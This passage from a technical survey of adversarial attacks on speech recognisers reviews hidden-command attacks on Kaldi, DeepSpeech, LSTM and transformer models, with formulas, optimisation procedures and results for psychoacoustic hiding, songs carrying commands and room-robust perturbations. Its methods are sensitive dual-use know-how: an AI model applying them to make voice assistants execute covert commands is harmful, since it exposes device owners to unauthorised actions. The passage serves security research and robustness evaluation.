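Both sequences spell "see", but the second needs a smaller change because more of the "s" falls where the recording already sounds like an "s". Forced alignment, the procedure that prepares a hybrid recogniser's training data, finds the best-fitting sequence automatically. Schönherr and colleagues give it the target phrase instead of the true transcript. When the target phrase doesn't fit the recording at all, they use equal division.

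The loss then measures how far the network's scores are from the target states:

L = −Σₜ log P(sₜ | x)

Here sₜ is the target state at frame t and x is the recording. The loss falls as the network assigns more probability to the target states.

The HMM search comes after these scores and isn't part of the loss. The loss can omit it because the search returns the path with the highest total score, and the attacker can raise the target path's score until it is the highest. A language model that gives the target phrase a low probability makes this harder, but its influence is limited. Suppose it rates the sentence actually spoken as 100 million times more likely than the target. If the network scores the target state 10% above its rival at each of 200 frames, the advantage multiplies to 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, which is enough for the search to return the target. Real recognisers weight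 the two scores, so the exact numbers differ, but the same principle applies.

The gradient also has to pass through feature extraction, which is simple here because this Kaldi model uses logarithmic Fourier features. Each frame passes through four steps: multiplication by a fixed window, a Fourier transform, squaring and a logarithm. The first two only multiply and add the samples with fixed weights. If the Fourier transform gives a + ib at some frequency, the feature is

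χ = log(a² + b²), with ∂χ/∂a = 2a / (a² + b²) and ∂χ/∂b = 2b / (a² + b²)

Schönherr and colleagues added these steps to the front of the network as extra layers, so a single gradient runs from the HMM-state scores back to the samples without inverting the features. The formula also shows that the recogniser is most sensitive at frequencies with low amplitude. The size of the gradient is 2/√(a² + b²), where √(a² + b²) is the amplitude, so at one-tenth of the amplitude the same small change moves the feature ten times as far.

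### Keeping the change below the threshold of hearing

A loud sound masks quieter ones near it in frequency and time, and MP3 compression uses this to discard parts of a recording that people wouldn't miss. Schönherr and colleagues use the same model of hearing to calculate how much sound they can add at each moment and frequency before people notice, a method they call psychoacoustic hiding.

During the attack, they compute a margin at every moment and frequency:

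margin = H − D + λ

The margin is H − D + λ, where H is the hearing threshold in decibels, D is the level of the change so far, and λ is an allowance that the attacker chooses. The attacker scales the gradient by this margin, so the search mostly changes the sound where there is room left and makes no further change where the margin is zero or negative. For example, if a change is already 10 dB above the threshold, the margin is −10 dB with no allowance and the change stops growing. With an allowance of 20 dB, the margin is +10 dB and the change can grow further.

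They tested the attack on a Kaldi model trained on more than 80 hours of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*, with a dictionary of over 100,000 words. With equal division and no hearing thresholds, 500 steps on 70 recordings gave a target WER of 1.43%, but the change was clearly audible, exceeding the hearing thresholds by an average of 11.62 dB over all times and frequencies. Applying the thresholds with an allowance of 20 dB reduced the excess to 7.04 dB but raised the target WER to 64.29%. Adding forced alignment lowered the excess to 5.49 dB and the target WER to 36.43%.

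The table gives results for the full attack on speech at different allowances, again with 500 steps.

| Allowance (λ) | Target WER | Average excess over hearing thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| no thresholds applied | 2.14% | 10.11 dB |
| 50 dB | 6.96% | 6.67 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.07% | 6.53 dB |
| 30 dB | 16.43% | 5.88 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.69% | 4.70 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.21% | 3.05 dB |

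The quietest attacks mostly fail within 500 steps. At an allowance of 0 dB, Kaldi output many words that were not in the target phrase, probably from the original sentence. Doubling the steps halved the error rate to 7.50% at 30 dB but barely helped at 0 dB. Music hides the change better than speech. With no allowance, the target WER for music was 77.08% and the excess was only 2.02 dB.

The paper's abstract reports success in up to 98% of cases with less than two minutes of computation for ten seconds of audio, but these figures come from different settings. The 98% comes from a test on 100 random pairs of recordings and target phrases, in which the attack could run for up to 5,000 steps and counted as a success only if Kaldi produced the exact phrase. Success rates ranged from 91% for music with no allowance to 98% for speech with an allowance of 40 dB. The two-minute figure is for 500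 steps on a six-core processor, so a recording that needs all 5,000 would take up to about 20 minutes, which is still little time for an attacker who prepares it in advance.

The test also left out phrases that were too long for their recordings, with more than six phonemes per second. In a separate experiment, the error rate was lowest at about four phonemes per second and rose clearly at higher rates. "Open the front door" has about 14 phonemes, so it needs 3.5 seconds of speech at four phonemes per second. Each phoneme then gets about 250 milliseconds, compared with 40 in the attack on Sphinx. This is probably because Carlini and colleagues built their sound from scratch, while a hidden phrase has to override existing speech with a change that people can barely hear.

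### What listeners noticed

Schönherr and colleagues ran two listening tests, both with headphones in a soundproofed room. In the first, 22 people transcribed original and altered recordings. They got 12.59% of the words wrong in the originals and 12.61% in the altered ones, so the attack didn't make the speech harder to understand. Nobody made out the hidden phrases. When the researchers played the perturbation alone, nobody recognised it as speech.

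The second test measured whether people could hear any difference. Thirty people compared altered versions of speech, music and birdsong with the originals and rated the quality of each from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded three people for unreliable ratings. The rest almost always rated the originals close to 100. Attacks that used hearing thresholds scored significantly higher than attacks that didn't, but usually lower than the originals. The altered versions often scored above 80 for only one recording, which was of birdsong.

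Listeners therefore can't understand the hidden words, but they can usually hear the noise when they compare the altered audio directly with the original. A victim would rarely have the original. However, both tests used only attacks that had succeeded within 500 steps, and most attacks with no allowance don't succeed in that time, so the listeners may have heard the easier cases, in which a small change was enough.

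### Commands hidden in songs

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *CommanderSong*, also attacked Kaldi but hid their commands in songs, which an attacker could spread by radio or online video. They first ran a synthetic recording of the command through Kaldi and noted the most likely HMM-state identifier at each frame. For the first vowel of "Echo", for example, the sequence was 6383 followed by 5760 seven times. They then changed the song until its identifiers matched:

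minimise ‖g(x + δ) − b‖₁ such that no sample changes by more than a fixed limit

Here x is the song, g gives the most likely identifier at each frame, and b is the sequence taken from the command. As with image labels, a useful gradient has to be computed from the probabilities used to choose the identifiers.

In Yuan and colleagues' attack, the timing of the hidden command comes from a synthetic voice, although the attacker can shorten the command by removing repeated frames. Forced alignment instead fits the timing to the sounds already in the recording. Yuan and colleagues also didn't use a model of hearing, and limited only how much each sample could change.

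CommanderSong hid 12 commands in 26 songs, producing more than 200 altered songs. When the files were fed directly to Kaldi, it recognised every word of every command. The signal-to-noise ratio was between 14 and 18.6 dB. The paper describes this as a perturbation of less than 4% that should be too slight to notice, but that figure refers to power. The perturbation's amplitude was 12% to 20% of the music's. In a survey of 204 people, 15% of listeners reported something abnormal in soft music and 28% in rock, though nobody recognised a word of the commands. All the songs in the survey were altered, so it is unclear how many people would have reported a problem with the originals.

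Schönherr and colleagues compared the two attacks by SNR and found 21.8 dB for their own, with an allowance of 20 dB, and 15.3 dB for CommanderSong. The comparison favours psychoacoustic hiding but isn't exact, because the two teams attacked different Kaldi models with different recordings, and SNR doesn't account for masking.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that sounds in the song combine with the perturbation to form the phonemes that Kaldi recognises. The attack failed when they played the perturbation to Kaldi without the song. It worked when they used silence in place of a song, but the result sounded like the spoken command.

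### What happens in a real room

A perturbation that works when the audio file is fed directly to the recogniser often fails when a loudspeaker plays it. Yuan and colleagues found that noise 15 dB below the altered song made the direct attack fail almost every time. To make the attack more robust, they added random noise to the song at each stage of the search, so that the search kept only perturbations that worked despite the noise.

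They then played two commands through three loudspeakers in a meeting room, recorded them with an iPhone 1.5 metres away and passed the recordings to Kaldi. The success rate, which counts words rather than complete commands, ranged from 60% to 96%, depending on the loudspeaker and the command. If Kaldi gets one digit wrong in the 12-word command "Okay google call one one zero one one nine one two zero", the command still scores 92% but calls the wrong number.

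The perturbation also had to be much louder. The SNR fell below 2 dB, so the perturbation had more than 80% of the song's amplitude. About 65% of listeners noticed something abnormal, but nobody identified the command, and most of those who named a source of noise blamed the loudspeaker or radio.

Random noise is a poor model of a room, because a room also adds echoes. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *IMPERIO*, simulated these echoes during the attack. The sound that reaches the microphone is approximately

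x_h(n) = Σₘ h(m) × x(n − m)

Here x(n) is sample n of the recording, and h is the room impulse response, which gives the strength of the sound arriving after each delay. If h is 1 at zero delay, 0.5 at a delay of 160 samples and 0 at all other delays, the microphone picks up the recording plus an echo of half the amplitude 10 milliseconds later.

An attacker usually doesn't know h, so Imperio looks for a recording x′ that works in many rooms:

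maximise over x′ the average over rooms h of P(y* | x′ played in room h)

Here y* is the target phrase. A simulator samples a room up to 15 metres long and wide, places the loudspeaker and microphone in it, and sets the reverberation time, the time a sound takes to fade by 60 dB. The echo calculation becomes another layer in front of the feature extraction, so the gradient still reaches the waveform. The attack switches to a new simulated room after every ten steps.

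Imperio counts an attack as successful only if Kaldi transcribes the target phrase without error after the sound has travelled through a real room. The table gives the results for speech in a laboratory with adjustable reverberation. The researchers computed 20 examples for each setting and played each usable one five times. The two columns correspond to simulations with 32 and 512 milliseconds of echo, at 16,000 samples a second.

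| Reverberation time | Target WER and full successes, 32 ms of echo | Target WER and full successes, 512 ms of echo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 s | 42.2%, 5 of 20 | 33.3%, 2 of 20 |
| 0.51 s | 68.9%, 1 of 20 | 42.0%, 2 of 20 |
| 0.65 s | 91.6%, 0 of 20 | 68.7%, 2 of 20 |

Simulating longer echoes lowered the error rate in every comparison but required louder perturbations and four times as much computation. Ten seconds of audio took up to 80 minutes with the shorter simulation, so the longer simulation could take more than five hours. Hearing thresholds made the attack much less reliable. At a reverberation time of 0.42 seconds, they raised the target WER from 33.3% to 69.6% with the longer simulation. With the shorter simulation at the same reverberation time, they reduced the number of full successes from five to none.

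Schönherr and colleagues also tried the attack in a lecture room, a meeting room and an office. Two of 20 examples worked in the lecture room and one in each of the other rooms. No example worked in the lecture or meeting room when furniture blocked the direct path, but one worked in the office when the loudspeaker was outside an open door. The successes are too few to rank the rooms, but they show that a targeted attack on a hybrid recogniser can work in a room the attacker has never entered. A low success rate is less of an obstacle than it seems, because an attacker can compute many examples and keep the few that work.

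The paper also claims that attacks designed for rooms in general clearly outperform those adapted to a particular room. The average error rates support this. For speech, the target WER was 42.2% for the general attack and 65.0% for the adapted one. But across speech, music and birdsong, each version had six full successes out of 60, and full success is the paper's own measure of a real attack.

All these attacks on Kaldi need the model's weights. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020), some of whom had worked on CommanderSong, attacked commercial devices without access to the weights in *Devil's Whisper*. However, according to the Imperio paper, people can make out the hidden text in that attack if they know what it is. Imperio needs only a gradient from the network's output back to the waveform, so Schönherr and colleagues expect the same method to work on recognisers that have no HMM.

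## How are recurrent recognisers attacked?

Researchers had attacked recognisers without an HMM before Imperio. Between 2017 and 2019, they learned to compute a gradient through an entire recurrent recogniser, from the transcript back to the sound, and used it to make the recogniser output whole sentences of their choice.

These results are dated, but they shaped later comparisons between architectures. DeepSpeech and DeepSpeech 2 remained the usual test systems long after newer recognisers had overtaken them. Five of the nine attacks that Huynh and colleagues tabulated in 2022 targeted one of the two. In the same year, Olivier and Raj noted that most attack papers still relied on such baselines, although speech recognition had moved on to transformers.

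### Houdini

An attacker who wants any wrong transcript would like to raise the word error rate directly. The rate changes only when a word changes, so it has no useful gradient. Attackers can raise the CTC loss instead, but there is no guarantee that the error rate will rise with it. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, proposed a substitute that stays closer to the error rate:

H = P( g(y) − g(ŷ) < γ ) × ℓ(ŷ, y)

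Here y is the true transcript, ŷ is a wrong one, g is the network's score for a transcript, ℓ is the word error rate, and γ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose ŷ has a word error rate of 0.4. If the two transcripts have equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and H is 0.2. If ŷ leads by 2, the probability is 0.977 and H is 0.39. As the lead grows, H approaches the word error rate of 0.4 but never exceeds it.

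Unlike the error rate, H has a simple gradient:

∇ₓH = (1/√2π) × e^(−d²/2) × ℓ(ŷ, y) × (∇ₓg(ŷ) − ∇ₓg(y)), where d = g(y) − g(ŷ)

The attack therefore raises the score of the wrong transcript and lowers the score of the right one. In their speech tests, Cisse and colleagues capped how much any input value could change, which turns their formula into FGSM. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so the factors in front of the last bracket, including the word error rate, have no effect because they are all positive. Houdini's advantage in these tests probably came from pushing towards a particular wrong transcript as well as away from the right one.

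Cisse and colleagues attacked a recogniser similar to DeepSpeech 2, with two convolutional layers and seven bidirectional LSTM layers. Before the attack, it got 12% of words wrong on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. They perturbed all 2,620 recordings in the clean test set, using "Forty Two" as the wrong transcript each time. At the smallest perturbation they tried, the word error rate was 20% with the CTC loss and about 46% with Houdini. But only about 4.5% of characters were wrong, so many of the wrong words were probably just misspelled.

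About 100 people then took a listening test. They heard an original and an altered recording, followed by one of the two again, and were asked which it was. They were right 53.73% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The paper doesn't state how large the perturbations in this test were, so it is unclear how much damage an inaudible perturbation could do.

The researchers' targeted attacks worked only when the target sounded like the original. For a recording of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier", they aimed for "a green thank saint frenzier" and got "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". With less similar targets, the transcript was wrong but not close to the target. They concluded that targeted attacks were much harder on speech recognisers than on image systems. Within months, Carlini and Wagner showed that a better search could produce any target phrase.

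### The CTC loss in three frames

The Carlini-Wagner attack on speech uses the CTC loss to measure how close the recogniser is to the target phrase. Suppose a recording has three frames, the only symbols are "n", "o" and the blank, and the attacker wants "no". There are 27 possible sequences of symbols, and five of them reduce to "no":

n n o, n o o, n o –, n – o, – n o

If the three symbols are equally likely in every frame, each sequence has a probability of 1/27, so

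P("no") = 5/27 ≈ 0.185 and CTC loss = −ln(5/27) ≈ 1.69

The single letters "n" and "o" are each slightly more likely than "no", at 6/27, because six sequences reduce to each of them.

The gradient depends on how many alignments use each symbol in each frame. Four of the five alignments begin with "n" and one begins with a blank, so raising the probability of "n" in the first frame helps four times as much as raising that of the blank. The alignments are more evenly divided in the middle frame, where two use "n", two use "o" and one uses the blank.

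If a perturbation raises the probability of "n" to 0.6 in the first frame and leaves 0.2 each for "o" and the blank, P("no") rises to 0.289 and the loss falls to 1.24. "No" is now the most likely transcript, ahead of "n" at 0.267, although the attacker never chose a frame for the "o". Real recordings have far too many alignments to list, but dynamic programming can compute their total probability efficiently by combining partial alignments.

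### The Carlini-Wagner attack on DeepSpeech

The attack in *Audio Adversarial Examples* targets Mozilla's open-source version of DeepSpeech, the predecessor of DeepSpeech 2. This recogniser computes MFCCs for 50 frames a second, passes them through LSTM layers and outputs one set of symbol probabilities per frame. The attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c × CTC-loss(x + δ, t) such that dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

This is the Carlini-Wagner attack on images, with the CTC loss for the target phrase t in place of the loss on a label and an added limit on the perturbation. The limit τ applies to the largest change to any sample, compared with the loudest sample in the recording:

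dBₓ(δ) = 20 log₁₀(max |δᵢ|) − 20 log₁₀(max |xᵢ|)

At −20 dB, for example, the largest change is a tenth of the recording's peak.

A search that minimises the largest change directly tends to oscillate around a solution. Carlini and Wagner therefore start with a large limit τ on that change and search until DeepSpeech outputs the target. They then lower τ, continue from the current perturbation, and repeat until the search finds no solution. Each search ran for up to 5,000 steps and took about an hour on one graphics card, or a few minutes per recording when they ran ten at once.

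They tested the attack on 100 recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers' speech, with ten random target phrases for each, excluding phrases too long for the recording. DeepSpeech output the exact target every time. The mean distortion was −31 dB, so the largest change was about 2.8% of the recording's peak. The 95% interval ran from −15 to −45 dB, or about 18% to 0.6% of the peak.

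The paper likens −31 dB to the difference between a person talking and the background noise in a quiet room. This comparison probably understates how loud the perturbation is, because the measure compares peaks. Speech has short peaks and long quieter stretches, while a perturbation can stay near its limit throughout. If a recording has a peak of 0.5 and a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05, a perturbation at −31 dB can change every sample by 0.014, which would give a signal-to-noise ratio of only 11 dB.

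Some targets need more distortion than others:

- Each extra character in the target adds about 0.1 dB.
- Making DeepSpeech output nothing takes less than −45 dB.
- Filling every frame with a character, which gives 50 characters a second, takes −18 dB on average.
- Turning five-second clips of classical music into chosen phrases takes −20 dB on average and up to 20,000 steps.

Carlini and Wagner also found that longer recordings were easier to attack, partly because silencing speech takes little distortion. A long recording contains many sounds, so the attacker can silence the ones that don't fit and keep a sequence already close to the target. With a short recording, the attacker has to create new sounds.

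Minimising the CTC loss makes the perturbation larger than necessary. In the three-frame example, the loss keeps falling as "n" rises from 0.6 to 1 in the first frame, although "n" is already the most likely symbol there. Carlini and Wagner therefore added a second stage. It keeps the alignment found in the first stage and applies the loss from their image attack to each frame separately, so a frame adds nothing to the loss once its target symbol is the most likely. Each frame also has its own weight, because some characters are harder to produce than others. This reduced the mean distortion to −38 dB, less than half the previous amplitude. The result is reliable only with greedy decoding, which takes the most likely symbol in each frame. With beam search, the transcript was often closer to the target than to the original but did not match the target exactly.

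The attacker needs DeepSpeech's weights and must feed the audio file directly to the recogniser. The attack stopped working when a loudspeaker played the recording, and even slight random noise could make it fail. Making the perturbation survive noise at −30 dB raised the distortion by about 10 dB, and making it survive MP3 compression raised it by about 15 dB. Carlini and Wagner left open whether the attack would transfer to other recognisers and whether one perturbation could work on any recording.

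### Following a gradient back through time

In DeepSpeech, a gradient has to pass back through about 50 LSTM steps to cover one second of sound. In a simple recurrent layer with a single number per frame, the influence of frame t on frame t + k is a product of k factors:

∂hₜ₊ₖ / ∂hₜ = (U × f′ₜ₊₁) × (U × f′ₜ₊₂) × … × (U × f′ₜ₊ₖ)

U is the recurrent weight, and f′ is the slope of the nonlinear function at each frame. If every factor is 0.9, the product over 50 frames is 0.005 and the later letter contributes almost nothing to the gradient. If every factor is 1.1, the product is 117 and distant letters can outweigh nearby ones.

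Abdullah and colleagues argue that this makes recurrent recognisers harder to attack. According to Huynh and colleagues, Gong and Poellabauer encountered vanishing gradients in an early attack on a speech model and replaced its recurrent layers with convolutional ones.

LSTM layers reduce gradient fading by carrying a memory from frame to frame, with a gate that sets how much of it remains. If the gate keeps 99% at each frame, 61% of the gradient along that path remains after 50 frames. Fading also matters less to an attacker than it might appear, because a letter depends mostly on the sound around it, and the nearest samples still receive a useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner also used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each sample's step to the recent size of its gradient, so a sample with a small but consistent gradient can still change.

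Long perturbations are also difficult because the effect of changing one sample depends on the others. Ten seconds of audio contain 160,000 samples. The gradient describes the effect of changing each one while the rest stay fixed, but every step of the attack changes them all. A change to the first word alters the network's state when it reaches the last word, so the attacker has to keep correcting the perturbation there.

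This is consistent with Carlini and Wagner's finding that the CTC loss fell quickly at first and then levelled off when they followed the initial gradient in a straight line. In that example, DeepSpeech produced the target only when the loss was below 10, and only the search that kept recomputing the gradient brought the loss that low.

The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on every recording against DeepSpeech, but it doesn't do so against all recurrent recognisers. Olivier and Raj later ran it for 5,000 steps against two LSTM recognisers. It produced the target transcription for 91% of recordings on the one with CTC, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 23 dB, and for 66% on the one with an attention decoder, at 14 dB.

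### Making the perturbation harder to hear

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, attacked a more accurate recurrent recogniser. It came from Lingvo, a Google toolkit, and followed the LAS design, with convolutional and LSTM layers in the encoder and an LSTM decoder. It got 4.47% of words wrong on 1,000 recordings from LibriSpeech's clean test set, where the Houdini model had got 12% wrong. An attention decoder has no CTC loss to attack, so the attack uses the loss on each token of the target:

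L_net = −Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x + δ)

Here yᵢ is the i-th token of the target. The attacker doesn't have to choose an alignment, because the decoder computes its attention weights from the altered sound.

To hide the perturbation, Qin and colleagues use masking thresholds, as in the psychoacoustic attack on Kaldi, but add them to the loss as a penalty:

L_θ = average over frequencies k of max( p_δ(k) − θ(k), 0 )

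Here p_δ(k) is the level of the perturbation at frequency k, and θ(k) is the masking threshold, the level below which the original sound masks the perturbation. A perturbation 6 dB above the threshold at some frequency adds 6 to the sum, while one below the threshold adds nothing.

Qin and colleagues split the search into two stages because it worked poorly when it had to fool the recogniser and hide a large perturbation at the same time. The first stage looks for a small perturbation that produces the target, ignoring the thresholds. It takes 1,000 steps and uses a shrinking limit like the one in the DeepSpeech attack. The limit starts at 2,000 on the 16-bit scale, which runs to about 32,768, and falls by at least a fifth each time a check finds that the attack works.

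The second stage removes the limit on individual samples and minimises L_net + α × L_θ for 4,000 steps. The weight α starts at 0.05. Every 20 steps, it rises by 20% if the recogniser still outputs the target, and every 50 steps, it falls by 20% if the recogniser does not. The search therefore makes the perturbation harder to hear until the attack fails, then gives more weight to the target again.

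Qin and colleagues paired the 1,000 recordings with 1,000 other sentences of similar length, and their attack made the recogniser output every target exactly. Before the attack, it had transcribed only 58.6% of the original sentences without a mistake. Olivier and Raj measured a 66% attack success rate on their LSTM recogniser with an attention decoder. The two studies used different models and chose targets differently, so their results don't show which of these caused the gap in success rates.

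Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online for the listening study and excluded three who failed control questions. Each participant wore headphones and took one of three tests. The study also included Carlini-Wagner perturbations for the same target phrases.

| Listeners' response | Unaltered audio | Carlini-Wagner | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single recording | 19% | 66% | 23% |
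| Picked the original as the more natural of two recordings | 50% expected by chance | 82% | 66% |
| Judged the recording identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |

The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant, so people who heard only the altered recording had little reason to suspect anything. Listeners who could compare it with the original still noticed a difference more often than chance. The 66% for the Carlini-Wagner attack shows that its perturbations were often audible, despite their low peak levels.

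None of these perturbations worked in simulated rooms. Qin and colleagues therefore computed new ones for 100 recordings, using 1,000 random rooms for the search and 100 others for the test. They first looked for a perturbation that worked in one room, then raised the limit on the change to each sample by 300 or 400 and required the attack to work in ten random rooms at once.

| Audio played in simulated rooms | Sentences fully correct or attacks fully successful | WER or target WER |
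|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | 31.37% | 15.42% |
| Robust attack, limit raised by 300 | 62.96% | 14.45% |
| Robust attack, limit raised by 400 | 64.64% | 13.83% |
| Robust attack with masking penalty | 49.65% | 22.98% |

Qin and colleagues made perturbations that were hard to hear and others that were robust to simulated echoes, but not perturbations that were both. In a second listening study, participants reported noise in 100% of the robust examples and 6% of the originals. Adding the masking penalty lowered the rate for robust examples only to 83%. For 19% of the robust examples, the search found no less audible version that still worked in enough rooms.

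They also acknowledged that the attack did not fully work through a real loudspeaker and microphone. Schönherr and colleagues' Imperio attack did work that way for some recordings, but only on a hybrid HMM recogniser.

### One perturbation for any recording

An attack that takes minutes or hours to compute for each recording is too slow for live speech. A universal perturbation avoids this delay because the attacker computes it once and can add it to any recording. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) tested this approach on Mozilla's DeepSpeech in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*.

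The goal was only to make DeepSpeech's transcript useless. An attack counted as successful if the character error rate exceeded 50%, measured against DeepSpeech's transcript of the original recording. This threshold excludes attacks that cause only a few spelling mistakes.

The algorithm starts with a silent perturbation v and works through a set of training recordings:

1. Add v to the next recording. If the character error rate is already above 50%, move on.
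2. Otherwise, search for a small extra change r that pushes the error rate above 50%. The search raises the CTC loss on the original transcript and penalises large values of r.
3. Add r to v, and cut back any sample that exceeds the limit.
4. Repeat until v works on a large enough share of a separate set of recordings.

Neekhara and colleagues trained the perturbation v on 5,000 recordings from Common Voice and tested it on other recordings. v was 150,000 samples long, or about nine seconds. The table gives the results at different limits on v, measured in the same peak-based decibels as in the Carlini-Wagner attack.

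| Largest change to a sample (16-bit scale) | Mean distortion | Success rate | Mean character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −41.86 dB | 56.13% | 64% |
| 150 | −38.34 dB | 72.49% | 82% |
| 200 | −35.84 dB | 80.47% | 95% |
| 300 | −32.32 dB | 89.06% | 111% |
| 400 | −29.82 dB | 88.24% | 107% |

Success rates on the training recordings were only slightly higher, at 83.27% for a limit of 200, so v was not just overfitted to them. Random noise with the same maximum was far less effective. The perturbation must therefore exploit weaknesses that DeepSpeech has across many different sentences. It also worked on a recogniser based on WaveNet, a convolutional network, with success rates of 42.05% at a limit of 300 and 63.28% at 400. This suggests that the weaknesses are not specific to recurrent layers.

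The paper calls the perturbation "quasi-imperceptible" but reports no listening test, and its peak-based measure has the same drawback as before. In the experiments, v always started at the same moment as the recording. Someone playing v near a live speaker would usually mistime it, and the results don't show how well it would work when mistimed.

Carlini and Wagner had asked whether one perturbation could make any recording produce a chosen phrase. Neekhara and colleagues' perturbation prevents a correct transcript but can't force a chosen one. *DUAP* (2026), a paper on attacks against voice-controlled systems, credits Zong and colleagues with later developing universal perturbations that force a specific transcript.

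## Are transformers harder to fool than recurrent networks?

Whether transformers are harder to fool depends on the attack. Under PGD, which searches for the most damaging change within a fixed noise limit, transformers have usually made fewer errors than recurrent recognisers. But when the attacker searches for the quietest noise that will produce a particular sentence, transformers have usually been fooled with less noise than recurrent recognisers. Most of the evidence comes from three white-box studies on LibriSpeech, which differ in how well they isolate the encoder's effect from other factors.

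### DeepSpeech 2 and the Espresso transformer

Żelasko and colleagues trained both recognisers on the same 960 hours of speech, without data augmentation, and attacked them on the first 100 recordings of the clean test set. The column headings give the limit on the change to any audio sample, on a scale from −1 to 1. PGD took seven steps, each a fifth of that limit. FGSM and PGD almost never produced their target phrases, so the table shows the damage to the true transcript.

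| Recogniser and attack | No attack | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2, FGSM | 10.9% | 14.5% | 34.6% | 77.9% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| DeepSpeech 2, PGD | 10.9% | 15.2% | 46.4% | 97.5% | 111.5% | 111.1% |
| Transformer, FGSM | 4.4% | 4.7% | 10.2% | 65.3% | 108.0% | 105.0% |
| Transformer, PGD | 4.4% | 4.7% | 7.9% | 22.6% | 97.3% | 139.3% |
| Transformer without label smoothing, FGSM | 4.1% | 4.4% | 8.3% | 22.2% | 99.3% | 485.7% |
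| Transformer without label smoothing, PGD | 4.1% | 4.9% | 11.5% | 58.6% | 108.2% | 131.0% |

Under PGD, the gap is widest at a limit of 0.01. For speech of typical loudness, this gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 14 dB, so a listener would hear the noise. At 0.001, or 34 dB, the transformer still did much better, with 7.9% against 46.4%. At 0.1 and above, neither recogniser produced a usable transcript. Żelasko and colleagues write that the weakest PGD attack completely breaks DeepSpeech 2, but their table gives only 15.2% at that limit, compared with 10.9% without an attack.

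They also ran the two-stage attack that Qin and colleagues designed to be hard to hear, on 100 pairs of recordings and target sentences. The target WER was 5.1% for DeepSpeech 2 and 4.0% for the transformer, so both recognisers output almost exactly what the attacker chose.

These two figures don't show that the recognisers were equally easy to attack, because Żelasko and colleagues tuned the attack separately for each one to get a low target WER. On DeepSpeech 2, the search could initially change each sample by at most 0.01. On the transformer, the initial limit was 0.75, most of the way from silence to the loudest possible sample. The search lowers the limit as it succeeds, so the final perturbations may have been much quieter, but the results table doesn't include their loudness. If the larger limit was necessary, the transformer was harder to attack, the opposite of what the other two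 studies found.

### How much label smoothing explains

Label smoothing may have masked the transformer's gradients, which would explain why FGSM did more damage than PGD at a limit of 0.01. In ordinary training, the network can always lower its loss by moving the probability of the correct symbol closer to 1. Label smoothing gives it a slightly lower goal. With K possible symbols and a smoothing amount s, the goal for symbol k is

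qₖ = (1 − s) × [1 if k is correct, otherwise 0] + s / K

and the loss is −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the network's probability for symbol k. With ten symbols and s = 0.1, the goal is 0.91 for the correct symbol and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match these goals, so the network learns to keep all the wrong symbols about equally unlikely.

This could hinder an attack that takes small steps. If all the wrong symbols have about the same score everywhere near a recording, the gradient there barely shows which change would favour one of them. A single large step may leave this region. Żelasko and colleagues tested only the effect of removing label smoothing, not this mechanism.

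At a limit of 0.01, removing label smoothing closed 36 points of the 75-point gap to DeepSpeech 2 under PGD. But removing it also made FGSM much less damaging, so label smoothing mostly changed which attack worked better, and the PGD results alone exaggerate its effect. If an attacker tries both attacks and uses the more damaging one, the transformer's error rate is 65.3% with label smoothing and 58.6% without it, compared with 97.5% for DeepSpeech 2.

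At a limit of 0.001, the worse of the two attacks gave 10.2% for the transformer with label smoothing, 11.5% for the transformer without it and 46.4% for DeepSpeech 2. Label smoothing can't explain this gap, which is the study's best evidence of a real difference between the two recognisers. However, other forms of masking remain possible, and seven attack steps may be too few for the larger network. Even if the difference is real, it may not come from the encoder, because the transformer recogniser was also more accurate and decoded differently.

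### Two encoders with the same decoding method

Olivier and Raj removed several of these differences. They took LSTM and transformer recognisers from SpeechBrain, an open-source speech toolkit, all trained on the same 960 hours of speech. Each LSTM recogniser has a transformer counterpart with the same decoding method, either attention or CTC. They also tested three versions of wav2vec 2.0, a transformer encoder with self-supervised pretraining. They kept each attack's settings the same for all models.

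In their untargeted 100-step PGD attack, the transformers were harder to attack than the LSTMs, which agrees with the result for DeepSpeech 2 and Espresso. The models ranked nearly the same whether the attack limited the largest change to any sample or the total energy of the perturbation. Only the transformer with CTC moved in the ranking, and it did comparatively better under the limit on the largest change.

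The Carlini-Wagner attack reversed the order. The table gives its results on 100 recordings, along with those of a genetic attack that uses no gradients.

| Recogniser | WER, no attack | Carlini-Wagner: targets produced exactly | Carlini-Wagner: target WER | Carlini-Wagner: SNR | WER under genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, attention | 5.02% | 66% | 16.98% | 14 dB | 25.49% |
| LSTM, CTC | 6.15% | 91% | 4.63% | 23 dB | 24.27% |
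| Transformer, attention | 4.11% | 100% | 0% | 37 dB | 21.6% |
| Transformer, CTC | 5.88% | 100% | 0% | 40 dB | 20.63% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours of transcribed speech | 6.27% | 100% | 0% | 35 dB | 13.19% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 3.53% | 100% | 0% | 35 dB | 16.63% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, 960 hours | 2.85% | 100% | 0% | 32 dB | 11.08% |

A perturbation with 1% to 1.4% of the speech's amplitude was enough to make the transformers without pretraining produce any target. On the LSTMs, the perturbations had 7% of the speech's amplitude with CTC and 20% with attention, and still failed on some recordings. The LSTM perturbations were therefore 7 to 14 times as large for the same decoding method. The attack by Qin and colleagues gave almost the same results, with signal-to-noise ratios within 3 dB.

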